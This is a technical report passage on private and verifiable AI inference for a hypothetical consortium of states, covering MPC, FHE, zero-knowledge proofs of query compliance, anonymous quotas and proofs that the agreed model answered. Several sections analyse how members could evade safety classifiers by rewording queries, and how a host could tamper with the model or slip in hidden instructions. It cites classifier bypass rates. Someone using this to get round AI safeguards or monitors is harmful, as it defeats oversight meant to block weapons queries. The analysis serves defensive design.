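One common defence attaches a hidden tag to every number. The servers hold shares of a secret key *k*, which none of them knows, and for every value *v* they also hold shares of *kv*. If *k* is 9, the tag for 42 is 378, or 75 modulo 101. To add 10 to the value without anyone noticing, B would have to add 10*k* to the tag, which requires guessing *k*. The chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 101 here and negligible with the much larger numbers used in real systems.

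The tags add computation and network traffic to every multiplication, and the servers must also test their triples, usually by using up extra ones. If the check fails, an honest server stops, so B can still deny C an answer. The tags also don't show whether B started with the right share of the weights, so the members would have to fix the shares beforehand, for example by publishing commitments to them.

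Almost all published measurements omit protection against malicious parties. Das and colleagues found that 55 of the 62 systems assume honest-but-curious parties, and only four protect against malicious ones.

A protocol published in August 2026 shows that protection against malicious servers can add little overhead in some circumstances. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes how a client can send queries to two malicious servers that do not collude. Neither server learns anything about the query, and the client can verify the result using information that the model's owner publishes with the weights. The servers do no more work than they would for an ordinary query, and the protocol runs about 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA. For Llama 2 70B, the client stores only 179 megabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the whole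 model.

These savings depend on weights that everyone is allowed to know. If A and B ran the two servers, C could get private and verified answers, but A and B could each run the model in secret. C would also have to trust them never to combine the information their servers receive. Five rivals who want to control the model jointly would give up much of that control under this arrangement.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

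With FHE, C needs only one server and can let A run it. C creates a secret key, encrypts its query and sends the encrypted query to A along with evaluation keys, which let A compute on the encrypted numbers without reading them. A runs the model and returns an encrypted answer, which only C can decrypt.

The encryption used for private lookups lets A add hidden numbers and multiply them by numbers A knows. That is enough to multiply by the model's weights, but a language model also multiplies hidden numbers by each other, such as when scoring how relevant one token is to another. FHE allows both kinds of multiplication. Most FHE systems for neural networks use CKKS, a scheme named after its inventors' initials, which works with approximate decimal numbers.

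CKKS packs many numbers into one ciphertext. In the settings that Huang and colleagues tested, a ciphertext has 32,768 slots, and a single operation acts on all of them at once. The slots can't interact directly, so the server must rotate the list to combine them. For example, to add up (2, 3, 5, 7), it rotates the list by one place to get (3, 5, 7, 2) and adds this to the original, which gives (5, 8, 12, 9). It then rotates that result by two places and adds again to get (17, 17, 17, 17). Rotations are slow, so arranging the numbers well saves a lot of time. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation…*, ran the same model with a new arrangement and an older one. The new system, Themis, was 4.5 times as fast.

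Each ciphertext also allows only a limited number of successive multiplications. CKKS stores decimals as large whole numbers, for example 1.5 as 1,500 and 2.25 as 2,250. Their product is 3,375,000, which the server divides by 1,000 to restore the scale. Each such step uses up part of the ciphertext's capacity, called a level, while small errors from the encryption build up. When no levels remain, the server must refresh the ciphertext by bootstrapping. The server runs the decryption formula on the encrypted number using an encrypted copy of C's key, so the result is a fresh ciphertext and the server never sees the number inside. Bootstrapping is slow and often takes most of the running time.

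CKKS can only add and multiply, so the server has to replace exponentials and other functions with polynomials. The polynomial 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 is a good substitute for exp(*x*) near zero. At *x* = 0.1 both are about 1.105, but at *x* = 4 the polynomial gives 13 and the true value is 54.6. A wider range requires a polynomial of higher degree, which uses more levels and so more bootstrapping. Fan and colleagues measured the usual ranges on sample texts and added safety margins, but they note that this can't guarantee that every input will stay within range. An unusual question from C might therefore get a worse answer than it would without encryption, and A couldn't see that anything had gone wrong.

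Finding an exact maximum is so slow under FHE that designers avoid it. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, the FHE system for text replaced the maximum in softmax with a constant, with little loss of accuracy.

In these systems, A holds the weights in readable form. FHE therefore protects C's questions from A but doesn't stop A from secretly asking the model its own questions. The members could also encrypt the weights under a key they hold jointly. But multiplying two encrypted numbers is slower than multiplying an encrypted number by a known one, and the model does billions of these multiplications for every token.

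### MPC and FHE on the same machines

Huang and colleagues compared the methods on the same type of graphics processor, the Nvidia A6000. Their largest text model was BERT-Base, which has 110 million weights and analyses text but doesn't write it. The table gives the time in seconds for one input of 128 tokens. The distant servers take 70 milliseconds to exchange a message and its reply.

| Network | MPC with function secret sharing, keys ready | The same, including the keys | MPC with binary shares, including preparation | FHE |
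|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same site, 1 GB/s | 2.3 | 24 | 9.1 | 149 |
| Distant servers, 1 GB/s | 34 | 55 | 187 | 149 |
| Distant servers, 70 MB/s | 47 | 301 | 243 | 149 |

The FHE figure is partly an estimate, because the largest layer would need about 112 gigabytes of graphics memory and did not fit. The first row is unrealistic for a consortium because MPC relies on servers that don't collude, which Huang and colleagues point out is hard to guarantee when the servers are in the same place. For a single question sent between countries, FHE can be faster than MPC with binary shares. MPC does much better when many questions arrive together, because they can share each exchange of messages. With batches of 128 inputs and distant servers at 1 GB/s, MPC with binary shares handled about 20 times as many inputs per second as FHE.

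MPC with binary shares used the least energy, although with small models up to nearly half of that energy was used while waiting for messages. FHE used the most in nearly every setting. The ranking by cost is different because cloud companies charge for traffic between sites. Function secret sharing was expensive because its keys had to be transferred, whereas FHE had fairly low and predictable costs. At the $0.02 per gigabyte that Huang and colleagues used, the traffic for one token in the CrypTen test on Llama 2 7B would cost about $14.

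Better hardware should help FHE more than MPC, because processors improve faster than long-distance networks, whose signals can't travel faster than light. But Huang and colleagues calculated that even if computing sped up 100 times as much as networks, it would still be difficult for FHE to match function secret sharing with keys prepared in advance.

### A public chatbot that runs on encrypted data

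FHE for language models has improved quickly. Themis runs Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, on one Nvidia H100. Processing a 128-token prompt takes 366.4 seconds and 58.9 gibibytes of graphics memory. These figures exclude C's work to prepare and encrypt the prompt.

The Belgian company Belfort then released Bel-0, a public chatbot that runs Llama 3.1 8B under FHE on eight Nvidia B200 processors. De Poorter (2026) reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that the chatbot starts to answer within five seconds and then writes about two tokens per second. Faisal (2026) reports in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* that even the choice of the next token happens under encryption. According to WIRED magazine, cited in 4Nieuws' *Belfort AI* (2026), Bel-0 costs about 600 times as much as the same model without encryption and is 70 times slower.

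Belfort's *Current limitations* gives a speed of 1.7 tokens per second and a limit of 128 tokens for the prompt and 513 for the prompt and answer together. The system serves one user at a time and can't take follow-up questions. All users of the public version share one secret key, so anyone who obtains an encrypted prompt can decrypt it, and Belfort advises people to enter only test data. Separate keys work, and testers have used them, but each one needs about 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys on the server. B, C, D and E would need 180 gigabytes in all, which a data centre can easily store.

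The length limits matter more to a consortium, because a government would want to ask about whole reports. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the input's length. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by using a different kind of network, whose computation grows only in proportion to length. They use FHE for the large multiplications and MPC for the nonlinear steps, so the client has to take part throughout. Their system processes a 2,048-token document in 77.3 minutes on one A100, but with a small model of 12 layers.

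### Which figures can be compared

The measurements for language models come from very different conditions:

| System | Model | Input | Processors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrypTen, run by Zhao and Fang | Llama 2 7B | 512 tokens | Two A100s | 429 s for one token |
| The improved version by Zhao and Fang | Llama 2 7B | 512 tokens | Two A100s | 194 s for one token |
| Themis, by Fan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 128 tokens | One H100 | 366 s for the prompt |
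| Bel-0, by Belfort | Llama 3.1 8B | Up to 128 tokens | Eight B200s | 1.7 tokens per second |

The two rows from Zhao and Fang are comparable with each other, as are Themis and the older arrangement that Fan and colleagues ran on the same machine. Comparing CrypTen with Themis would be misleading because the prompts, processors and trust assumptions all differ. Bel-0 and Themis are more comparable, since both use CKKS on nearly the same model, but Bel-0 runs on eight newer processors, and its speed is for generating tokens after processing the prompt.

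Systems across the field are rarely tested under the same conditions. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs of their 62 systems for matching models, security assumptions, networks and accounting. In 95% of the pairs, at least one condition clearly conflicted. Only one pair matched on everything, and only because one team had rebuilt the other's system. Even those two teams disagree about whether to count the user's own preparation. Comparisons within a single study, like the one by Huang and colleagues, are therefore safer to rely on than rankings by headline speed.

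Das and colleagues also found that the largest model run with full cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights, a record unchanged since 2024. They stopped collecting papers in July 2026, so they did not include Bel-0 or the protocol by Gupta and colleagues, which can run a model with 70 billion weights if those weights are open.

### One long answer from a much larger model

Nobody has published a measurement of how long a private answer takes from a model as large as a consortium would want. The table gives rough estimates for a model with 405 billion weights writing 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. The first four rows are 1,000 times the time per token that Das and colleagues projected for this size from published results. The last row scales up from Bel-0's 1.7 tokens per second, assuming that the time grows in proportion to the number of weights on the same eight processors.

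| Method | Time per token | Time for 1,000 tokens | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC with function secret sharing (SIGMA), keys ready | 384 s | 4.4 days | 188 TB, plus 4,900 TB of keys |
| MPC between three parties (PUMA) | 2.6 hours | 108 days | 119 TB |
| FHE combined with MPC (BumbleBee) | 13 hours | 1.5 years | 43 TB |
| FHE, one query at a time (NEXUS) | 23 hours | 2.6 years | Very little |
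| FHE, scaled up from Bel-0 | 30 s | 8.3 hours | Very little |

The rows depend on different hardware and security assumptions, so only their rough magnitudes can be compared. SIGMA's time is for a full pass through the model, and a system that reused its work on earlier tokens would be faster. Moving SIGMA's keys alone would cost about $98,000 at $0.02 per gigabyte. The Bel-0 row is probably optimistic, because it leaves out the extra work of a longer text and assumes everything fits in memory. If the time grew as the number of weights raised to a power between 0.8 and 1.2, the range Das and colleagues tried, the answer would take between 4 and 18 hours.

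At 8.3 hours per answer, the consortium's maximum of 500 queries a day would occupy about 1,400 B200 processors around the clock. Five states could pay for that, but the delay would be a bigger problem for them, and it would be much longer with models that reason at length before they answer. If the model wrote 20,000 tokens of reasoning, C would wait about a week, and the consortium would need about 28,000 processors. These delays and processor requirements are why secure hardware, which Andreoletti and colleagues favour for large-scale use today, remains the main alternative to both methods.

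The protocol by Gupta and colleagues could be far more efficient than any method in the table, because its servers do no more computation than ordinary inference requires. But the members would have to accept that two of them each hold a complete copy of the model.

### What the inspectors cannot see

As with private lookups, the host sees when C uses the system. It also sees how large each query is. The length of the answer can leak because A can't recognise the end of an encrypted answer. Either C tells A when to stop, which reveals the length, or A always computes the maximum number of tokens, which wastes time.

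FHE also doesn't show that A ran the right model. Belfort acknowledges that a server could run something else and return the result as a valid encryption. A could also tamper with a computation and watch whether C sends the query again, an attack that Fan and colleagues exclude by assuming an honest-but-curious server. MPC with protection against malicious parties does better because an honest server would notice a departure from the agreed calculation. With FHE, C would need a separate proof of which model answered. Private computation can sometimes provide a check that takes little computation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes one that runs about 15 times faster than a leading zero-knowledge method on Llama 2 7B.

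The weapons rule becomes the hardest to enforce when queries are encrypted. The inspectorate can count C's queries and enforce the quota, but it can't tell a question about centrifuges from one about harbours. Keeping the encrypted queries for a later investigation doesn't help unless C agrees to decrypt them. The software that AI companies use to scan conversations for misuse can't read them either. The model may still refuse to answer, since its training has the same effect on encrypted queries, but only C would see the refusal. C could then reword the question and try again until it had used up its hundred queries for the day.

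## Can a member prove that a hidden query obeyed the rules?

C could check its query against the weapons rule before sending it, but the inspectors can't read the encrypted query, so they would have to take C's word for the result. With a zero-knowledge proof, C can instead convince them that the query passed without showing it to them.

### What a zero-knowledge proof is

A zero-knowledge proof has a prover, here C, and a verifier, here the inspectorate. They agree on a statement, and C holds secret evidence for it, called a witness. *NanoZK* (2026), a system for proving what a language model computed, relies on the three standard properties:

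- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of making the verifier accept.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

A small example uses arithmetic modulo 23. C has a secret number *k* = 7 and has published 2⁷, which is 13 modulo 23. (With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a feasible way to get from the published number back to *k*.) C proves that it knows *k* as follows:

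1. C picks a random number *r*, say 4, and sends *t* = 2⁴ = 16.
2. The inspectorate replies with a random challenge *e* between 0 and 10, say 3.
3. C sends *z* = *r* + *e* · *k* = 25, which it reduces to 3, because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23.
4. The inspectorate checks that 2ᶻ equals *t* · 13ᵉ. Both are 8, so it accepts.

An impostor who doesn't know *k* can prepare for only one challenge, so they succeed one time in 11, or almost never when the numbers are large. The inspectors learn nothing about *k*, because they could have made up the same three numbers themselves by choosing *e* and *z* first and then working out *t*. C can replace the inspectors' challenge with a hash of *t*, which reduces the exchange to a single message.

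### From a rule to a set of equations

For the weapons rule, C has to prove this statement:

> I know a query *q* that opens commitment *c*, and the agreed checker accepts *q*.

The inspectors know *c* and the checker. The witness is *q* together with the salt that C used in the commitment. C must prove that it knows this witness. If the commitment hides its contents even from unlimited computing power, it could in principle open to any query, so showing only that an acceptable query exists would prove nothing.

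C can't run the proof on an ordinary program. It first has to turn the checker into a list of equations, often called a circuit. Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues (2024), in *Zombie*, show how this works for a test of equality. Suppose the checker compares a letter of the query with a letter of a forbidden word. Let *x* be the difference between their character codes, and let *y* be 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. C must supply *y* and a helper number *w* such that

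*y* · *x* = 0 and *w* · *x* = 1 − *y*.

The two equations prevent C from lying about *y*. If the letters match, *x* is 0, and the second equation forces *y* to be 1. If they differ, the first equation forces *y* to be 0, and C satisfies the second by setting *w* = 1/*x*.

Because equations can't loop or branch, the circuit must repeat every loop as many times as the longest permitted query could need and include both outcomes of every "if".

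### The binding problem

A valid proof about *c* is of no use if C sends the AI a different query. C could commit to a question about harbours, prove that it passes, and then encrypt a question about centrifuges. C must therefore prove a third thing, that the ciphertext it sent to the host contains *q*.

Even that may not be enough, because some ciphertexts have more than one valid decryption. Suppose C encrypts a number by adding a secret key modulo 101 and sends 61. The message is 42 if the key is 19, and 7 if the key is 54. C could prove that 42 obeys the rules but let the AI receive 7.

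*Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem for computer networks. A middlebox inspects the traffic leaving a network, for example in a school that must by law block adult sites. Before visiting a site, a browser asks a directory service for the site's address. Many browsers now encrypt this request, so the middlebox can't tell which site the pupil wants. In the proposed system, the browser attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted request isn't for a blocked site, and the middlebox drops any request without a valid proof.

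The standard encryption for web traffic, TLS 1.3, allows a sender to construct a ciphertext that decrypts correctly under two different keys, so the browser has to prove that it used the same key the server will use. The opening messages of a connection determine this key, and the middlebox can see those messages. Proving the whole opening exchange took 94 seconds. Grubbs and colleagues reduced this to 16.5 seconds by reusing a check value the server already sends. The browser completes this proof once per connection and gives the middlebox a hash of the key. Each later proof only has to show that the browser used the key with that hash.

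The proof must also examine the right part of the message. In another test, the browser had to prove that its traffic was an ordinary web request by showing that the first line ended with the protocol's version number. If the browser could choose which line to check, it could put the required text in a later line, so the circuit finds the first line break itself. In the consortium, the checker would similarly have to cover the model's entire input, including any attached documents.

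How C would solve the binding problem depends on how it sends the query. With FHE, C must prove that it knows a key and a small error that turn *q* into the ciphertext it sent. C must also fix the key beforehand and show that the evaluation keys match that key, because the same ciphertext could decrypt to something else under another key.

With MPC, C commits to each share separately and proves that the committed shares add up to *q*. Each server then checks that the share it received matches its commitment. If A and C are allies, A could still change its own share after the check, which with additive sharing changes the query. To detect this, the servers have to start from the committed shares and use the hidden tags that expose later changes.

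These proofs don't help if A holds the whole model and is willing to run C's query without a proof. Grubbs and colleagues accept a similar limit, since users can still get around the middlebox by sending their requests through a hidden proxy.

### What the proofs cost

Grubbs and colleagues tested a blocklist of two million entries, too many to compare with the request one by one, so they sorted the list and committed to it with a tree of hashes. To show that "harbour" isn't on a list of forbidden words, C would prove that "deuterium" and "tritium" are neighbours on the list and that "harbour" comes between them alphabetically.

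Zhang and colleagues made the method faster and extended it to patterns, such as a licence number within 100 characters of the words "driving license". The last two rows of the table cover five such patterns, which Microsoft publishes to prevent leaks of bank, tax, passport and similar numbers.

| System | What the sender proves | Time to prove | Time to verify | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
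| Grubbs and colleagues | A 255-byte request isn't for a blocked site | 3.1 s | Under 5 ms | 128 bytes |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same | 0.37 s | 40 ms | 30 KB |
| Zhang and colleagues | A 100-byte message passes five pattern rules | 0.21 s | 29 ms | 21 KB |
| Zhang and colleagues | A 2,000-byte message passes the same rules | 6.4 s | 0.32 s | 49 KB |

Hardware explains part of the difference between the first two rows. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the older system would take 1.2 seconds on their machine.

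These times are a serious problem for a busy network. Zombie's middlebox handled at most 380 requests per second, even when it verified proofs in batches. The consortium, however, sends at most 500 queries a day, and the inspectorate could verify that many proofs of the slowest kind in under three minutes. A six-second delay would matter little to C if the encrypted answer took hours. Memory is more of a constraint, since the 2,000-byte proof used about 10 gigabytes. C could instead check a 10-kilobyte report in 100-byte pieces, which would take around 20 seconds. The pieces would have to overlap enough to catch phrases that cross a boundary.

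Zombie also lets the browser do part of the proving in advance. TLS combines each message with a stream of random-looking bytes that depends on the key but not on the message. Before the user types anything, the browser can prove that it generated this stream correctly, which reduces the added delay from about 400 to 250 milliseconds. Alternatively, the middlebox can let requests through and check the proofs afterwards. This adds no delay, but the inspectorate couldn't take back an answer about weapons. Zhang and colleagues mention a variant that would suit the consortium better, in which the middlebox forwards the request at once but holds back the response until the proof arrives.

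More than half of the equations in Zombie's pattern tests come from TLS decryption, which was not designed for proofs. The consortium could choose encryption that needs fewer equations. But neither system was tested on FHE ciphertexts or secret shares, so the table shows only the resources the checking itself might need.

The 128-byte proofs depend on a file that someone must generate in advance, and whoever generates it dishonestly can forge proofs, though not read the queries. This matters more among rivals, because if C generated the file, the others could not trust C's proofs. Zombie uses a different kind of proof that needs only public randomness.

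### Rules that need judgement

Some rules can be translated exactly into equations, so a valid proof means that C has kept the rule. For example, C can prove that it has not used more than 100 tickets, that its query is in the agreed format, that the text contains none of the listed strings, or that the sender is on a list of accredited officials.

The weapons rule is about subjects, which lists of strings define poorly. A ban on "centrifuge" would block a hospital's question about blood samples and allow one about fast-spinning drums that separate heavy gases. To judge what a query is about, the checker needs a learned classifier, a neural network trained on examples. C can in principle prove what a classifier decided, since a neural network is also arithmetic. However, steps such as softmax are hard to turn into equations, as *NanoZK* points out, and proofs about neural networks take far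 more computation than the proofs in the table.

A classifier also weakens what the proof establishes, because the inspectors learn only that the classifier accepted the query. If C finds a question about weapons that the classifier labels as one about hospitals, C can produce a valid proof that the question passed.

Accreditation can require judgement too, for example if the members admit only laboratories with satisfactory safety records. *πCreds* (2026) describes a system in which a language model inside a trusted execution environment reads an applicant's documents and issues a credential if they meet the criteria. The holder then proves possession of the credential with ordinary cryptography. Judgement is needed only once, but any error in it affects every later proof made with the credential.

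### Publishing or hiding the classifier

C needs the classifier's weights to produce the proof by itself, so the simplest arrangement is to publish them. All members can then test whether the classifier treats their questions fairly, and a published commitment to the weights ensures that everyone uses the same version. But C can also test as many wordings as it likes on its own machines, without using up its quota or alerting anyone, until it finds a forbidden question that passes.

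If the inspectorate keeps the classifier secret, C has to involve the inspectors in every check, and they can limit the number of attempts. For a list of forbidden strings, Grubbs and colleagues outline a fairly simple way to do this. The inspectorate scrambles each entry with a secret key *x*, by hashing it and raising the hash to the power *x*, and publishes the scrambled list. To scramble its own string without revealing it, C does the following:

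1. C hashes the string, raises the hash to a random power *r* and sends the result to the inspectorate.
2. The inspectorate raises this to the power *x* and sends it back.
3. C removes *r*, which leaves its string scrambled with *x*, and proves that the result isn't on the published list.

C learns about only one string per exchange, and the inspectors don't learn which string it tried. They would see how often C asked, but not that it was probing for gaps. Grubbs and colleagues didn't implement this method, and it doesn't extend to a neural network. If the classifier is secret, C and the inspectorate would have to run it jointly by MPC, or somebody would have to run it on the encrypted query.

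Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, took the second approach. The host runs a safety classifier under FHE on the same encrypted prompt that goes to the model, and gets an encrypted verdict *g*, which is 1 for a safe prompt and 0 for a harmful one. If *Y* is the model's answer and *R* a standard refusal, the host returns

*g* · *Y* + (1 − *g*) · *R*.

C decrypts this and finds either the answer or the refusal. The host sees neither the prompt nor the verdict. Because FHE is approximate, *g* may come out as 0.01 instead of 0, which would leave a faint trace of the forbidden answer. The host therefore adds random noise to refused answers to hide it.

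This design avoids the binding problem because the classifier and the model read the same ciphertext. In tests with an 8-billion-weight model, the encrypted verdicts matched the ordinary ones in 99.7% of cases. The classifiers themselves made many more mistakes. The best of the three, Llama Guard, let through an average of 39% of the prompts designed to get around the model's safety training. It let through 98.5% of attacks spread over several messages. It also refused 1.8% of harmless prompts, which would be about nine wrong refusals a day at 500 queries a day.

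Min and colleagues assume that the host follows the protocol. A could instead leave out the filter for an ally, or tune it to refuse C's questions about harbours. A would also be the member best able to evade the classifier, because only A could see it. The inspectors don't learn the verdicts, so they can't penalise a member whose queries the filter keeps refusing.

### Staying within the quota anonymously

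The quota is the easiest rule for members to prove they obeyed, even if they stay anonymous. The token dispenser described earlier is an anonymous credential, which lets a holder prove that it has an issuer's approval without revealing its identity.

Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, describe how such credentials usually enforce a limit. For each query, the member scrambles together its secret key, the date and a counter. It sends the result, called a nullifier, with a proof that the key belongs to an approved member and that the counter is within the limit. The verifier rejects any nullifier it has already seen that day. With a limit of 100, each key has only 100 different nullifiers a day. Akama and colleagues tested a draft internet standard of this kind, ARC, with this limit. A proof took 1.62 milliseconds to produce and 2.03 to verify, and added 1,248 bytes to the request.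 Their own system is 28 times faster to verify because it relies on secure hardware, but the consortium doesn't need the speed, since ARC would verify a full day's queries in about a second.

Crapis and Buterin add a penalty. Each user registers the hash of a secret key *k* and pays a deposit. As described earlier, each ticket has its own slope *a*, and each message with hash *x* reveals one point *y* = *k* + *a* · *x*. The nullifier is the hash of *a*, so two messages that use the same ticket have the same nullifier.

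Suppose C's key is 20 and the slope of its ticket is 7. C sends a message whose hash is 3, which reveals *y* = 20 + 7 · 3 = 41. It then reuses the ticket for a message whose hash is 5, which reveals *y* = 20 + 7 · 5 = 55. The server detects the repeated nullifier and compares the two points. *y* rises by 14 while *x* rises by 2, so the slope is 7, and *k* = 41 − 7 · 3 = 20. C registered the hash of 20, so the server can identify C, and anyone who knows *k* can claim the deposit. (Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a very large prime.) Sending the same message twice is harmless, because it gives the same point.

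The penalty exposes every query that C ever sent with the key *k*. Each slope is a hash of *k* and the ticket number, so anyone who learns *k* can compute all of C's nullifiers and find those queries. C could incur this penalty by accident, for example if two of its ministries used the same ticket. It could limit the damage by registering a new key regularly. In the consortium, rejecting the second query might be penalty enough. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2025) proposes a scheme that takes this approach, and in which the issuer can't link queries even with unlimited computing power.

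Their scheme also lets queries use different numbers of credits. If C holds 100 credits and spends three on a long question, it reveals only the number 3 and proves that the remainder isn't negative. To do this, it commits to the binary digits of 97, which are 1100001, and proves that each one is 0 or 1. A negative number can't be written this way. The issuer, which again should not be A, then signs a new token for the remainder without learning how much is left.

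Crapis and Buterin handle variable costs with refunds. Each request reserves the maximum cost *C*, and the server later refunds what the user didn't need. With deposit *D* and total refunds *R*, the user may use ticket number *i*, counting from zero, only if

(*i* + 1) · *C* ≤ *D* + *R*.

With a deposit of 10 and a maximum cost of 1 per request, a user can make ten requests, and refunds worth 4 allow four more. The user proves in zero knowledge that the deposit and refunds cover the maximum cost of every request, so the server doesn't learn their balance.

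### A stake that the server can burn but not keep

The algebra that exposes a reused ticket can't detect forbidden content, such as a question about weapons, so Crapis and Buterin require a second deposit, the policy stake. If the server finds that a request breaks its usage policy, it can have the stake destroyed, but it can't collect the money, because then it would profit from false accusations. Each burn goes on a public record with the request's nullifier and, optionally, a reason or a hash of the evidence, so outsiders can see how often the server has stakes destroyed.

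The server has to read the request to find a violation, and the other members want to keep A from reading it. The ban on keeping the money would also restrain A less than it restrains a company, because A may gain from a rival's loss even if it receives none of the money. C could dispute a false accusation only by revealing that the query was its own and showing it to the inspectors.

The inspectorate could hold the power to burn stakes instead, and use it when a member sends a query without a valid proof. Nobody would need to read the query, but this would catch only the violations that the checker detects.

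### Objections to the proposal

Readers of the proposal found several technical problems. One was in a second version, where the server keeps an encrypted running total of each user's refunds. The former Hugging Face engineer mentioned earlier noticed that the server would sign this total after one request and see the same total again with the next, and showed in a simulation that the server could use this to link all of a user's requests. Crapis then added a step that re-randomises the total each time. He also withdrew this version's support for sending several requests at once until he could work out the trade-offs.

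The engineer also suggested abolishing refunds, because their size reveals the length of each answer. Users would instead pay a flat price for one of a few fixed answer lengths, at an extra cost of perhaps 20 to 40%. One author replied that in their case the extra cost would be more like a hundredfold, because a request must reserve over $5 in case the answer is very long but costs about a cent on average. The consortium can avoid the issue by counting queries instead of tokens.

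Two readers pointed out that a user could cheat by making nine requests, deliberately reusing a ticket to expose their own deposit, and claiming the deposit back before the server had collected its fee. One suggested a waiting period before anyone can claim an exposed deposit. The other questioned whether a method designed to limit requests is suitable for payments. This matters little to the consortium, which would use the method only to limit requests.

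Other readers doubted that anyone needs the system. One argued that governments that want privacy will run their own models. Many may, but the five members want a model that none of them controls alone. The same reader made a stronger objection, that long-term users give themselves away through what they write. Crapis and Buterin's side conceded that users would also need a network that hides where messages come from, and probably a small local model that removes identifying details from prompts. They added that even then, a server might link 80% of someone's requests, but the other 20% would stay anonymous. C could not tell which of its queries those were.

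## Can the host prove that the agreed model gave the answer?

The proofs so far concern what members send, but the model rule concerns the answers they get back, so now A has to prove that it followed the rule. A could break the rule by giving the other members a smaller model and using the spare machines itself. It could also retrain the agreed model a little so that C gets bad advice about A's navy, or leave the model unchanged and add a hidden instruction before C's question.

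C would probably not notice if a different model gave the answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes judging a model by its output as unreliable, even when the answers are good. A proof would also protect A. If an honest answer turns out to be wrong, C may suspect sabotage, and without a proof A would have little evidence to defend itself.

A proof of inference establishes a statement like this:

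> The model with commitment *M*, given exactly the input *x*, produces the answer *y*.

The word "exactly" rules out hidden instructions. The members must also agree on how the model picks each token, because many systems choose at random among the likely ones. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* points out that a provider can then claim to have drawn any token that had some chance of coming up. The members could prevent this by always taking the most likely token, or by drawing the random numbers from a source that A can't influence.

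### How A builds the proof

A first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. Lim and Yong (2026) stress in *Seal, Then Sample* that a commitment binds A to particular weights but does not show that they belong to the agreed model, so the members must check this once. Anyone with a copy of the agreed model's weights can do so by recomputing the commitment.

The inspectorate can test the committed model without having a copy of it, using a method proposed in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). A commits to the weights, and only then does the inspectorate choose some test texts, so A can't tune the weights to them. A then proves how well the committed model predicts the texts. Any flaws that the tests miss remain in the agreed model, and a proof of inference wouldn't reveal them, because it shows only that this model gave the answer.

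The proof works with whole numbers, so A has to scale and round the weights, much as CKKS does with decimals. This can change the model's behaviour. In one of Lim and Yong's early tests, coarse rounding made a small model produce nonsense. With finer rounding, the rounded version chose the same next token as the original at about 85% of 334,705 test positions. The members should therefore test and approve the rounded version, and A should use it to answer queries.

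Next, A has to prove the matrix multiplications. Each number in the result comes from multiplying a row of weights by a column of inputs. Suppose the row is (3, 5) and the column is (2, 4), so the result is 3·2 + 5·4 = 26. The inspectors don't want to repeat billions of such sums, and they may not be allowed to see the weights. The sumcheck protocol lets them check the result at a random point instead:

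1. A turns both lists into straight lines. The row becomes *a*(*k*) = 3 + 2*k*, which is 3 at *k* = 0 and 5 at *k* = 1. The column becomes *b*(*k*) = 2 + 2*k*.
2. A multiplies the two lines and sends the product, *p*(*k*) = 6 + 10*k* + 4*k*².
3. The inspectors check that *p*(0) + *p*(1) is the claimed result. It is 6 + 20 = 26.
4. They pick a random *k*, say 10, and check that *p*(10) equals *a*(10) · *b*(10). Both are 506.

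Suppose A had secretly used the weight 4 instead of 5. It would get 22 and send the curve 6 + 8*k* + 2*k*², which passes step 3. But at *k* = 10 this curve gives 286, while the committed weights still give 506. The false curve meets the true one only at *k* = 0 and *k* = −1, so a random *k* from a very large range will almost certainly expose A.

Each round halves the list, so a row of 4,096 weights takes 12 rounds. The inspectors can also check a whole matrix at once by asking about a random mixture of its rows and columns. With this method, the prover's work grows with the number of entries in the matrices, as Qu and colleagues explain. The multiplication itself takes many more steps than there are entries.

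For step 4, the inspectors need *a*(10) and *b*(10). The first depends on the weights, and A uses a kind of commitment that lets it reveal this one value and prove it correct. The second depends on the layer's input, which is the previous layer's output, so A proves that output next in the same way. The proof thus works backwards from the answer to the prompt. To keep the weights secret, A also masks the values it sends with random numbers.

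Division and exponentials need a different method. Qu and colleagues let the prover supply the result and then prove it correct. To divide 17 by 5, A supplies the quotient 3 and the remainder 2. The equations check that 17 = 3·5 + 2, and a lookup in a table of permitted values confirms that the remainder is between 0 and 4. For exponentials, a public table lists every possible input with its output, and A proves that its pair is in the table. The tables in *NanoZK* have 65,536 entries, and using them for softmax and similar functions had almost no effect on how well the tested models predicted text. Earlier methods needed hundreds or thousands of equations for one such operation. Qu and colleagues prove all the normalisation layers of GPT-2 in under 30 seconds, while one of the earlier methods takes more than 4,000 seconds.

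### From GPT-2 to 400 billion weights

Researchers often test their systems on GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million weights. zkGPT, by Qu and colleagues, proves a GPT-2 inference in under 25 seconds on an ordinary server. But *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkGPT as a partial implementation that covers a single token. The DeepProve system covers the whole answer and checks the finished text instead of proving each step of its generation. It handles 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a newer Google model. Spreading the work over several machines raises the top speed to 1,855 tokens a minute.

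*NanoZK* proves each layer separately, so several machines can prove different layers at the same time. Every proof includes commitments to the layer's input and output, and the verifier checks that the output of one layer matches the input of the next. The full-layer measurements stop at a width of 128, whereas GPT-2 has a width of 768. The proving time for the whole of GPT-2 is only a projection, at about 14 minutes, or 2 minutes with twelve graphics processors.

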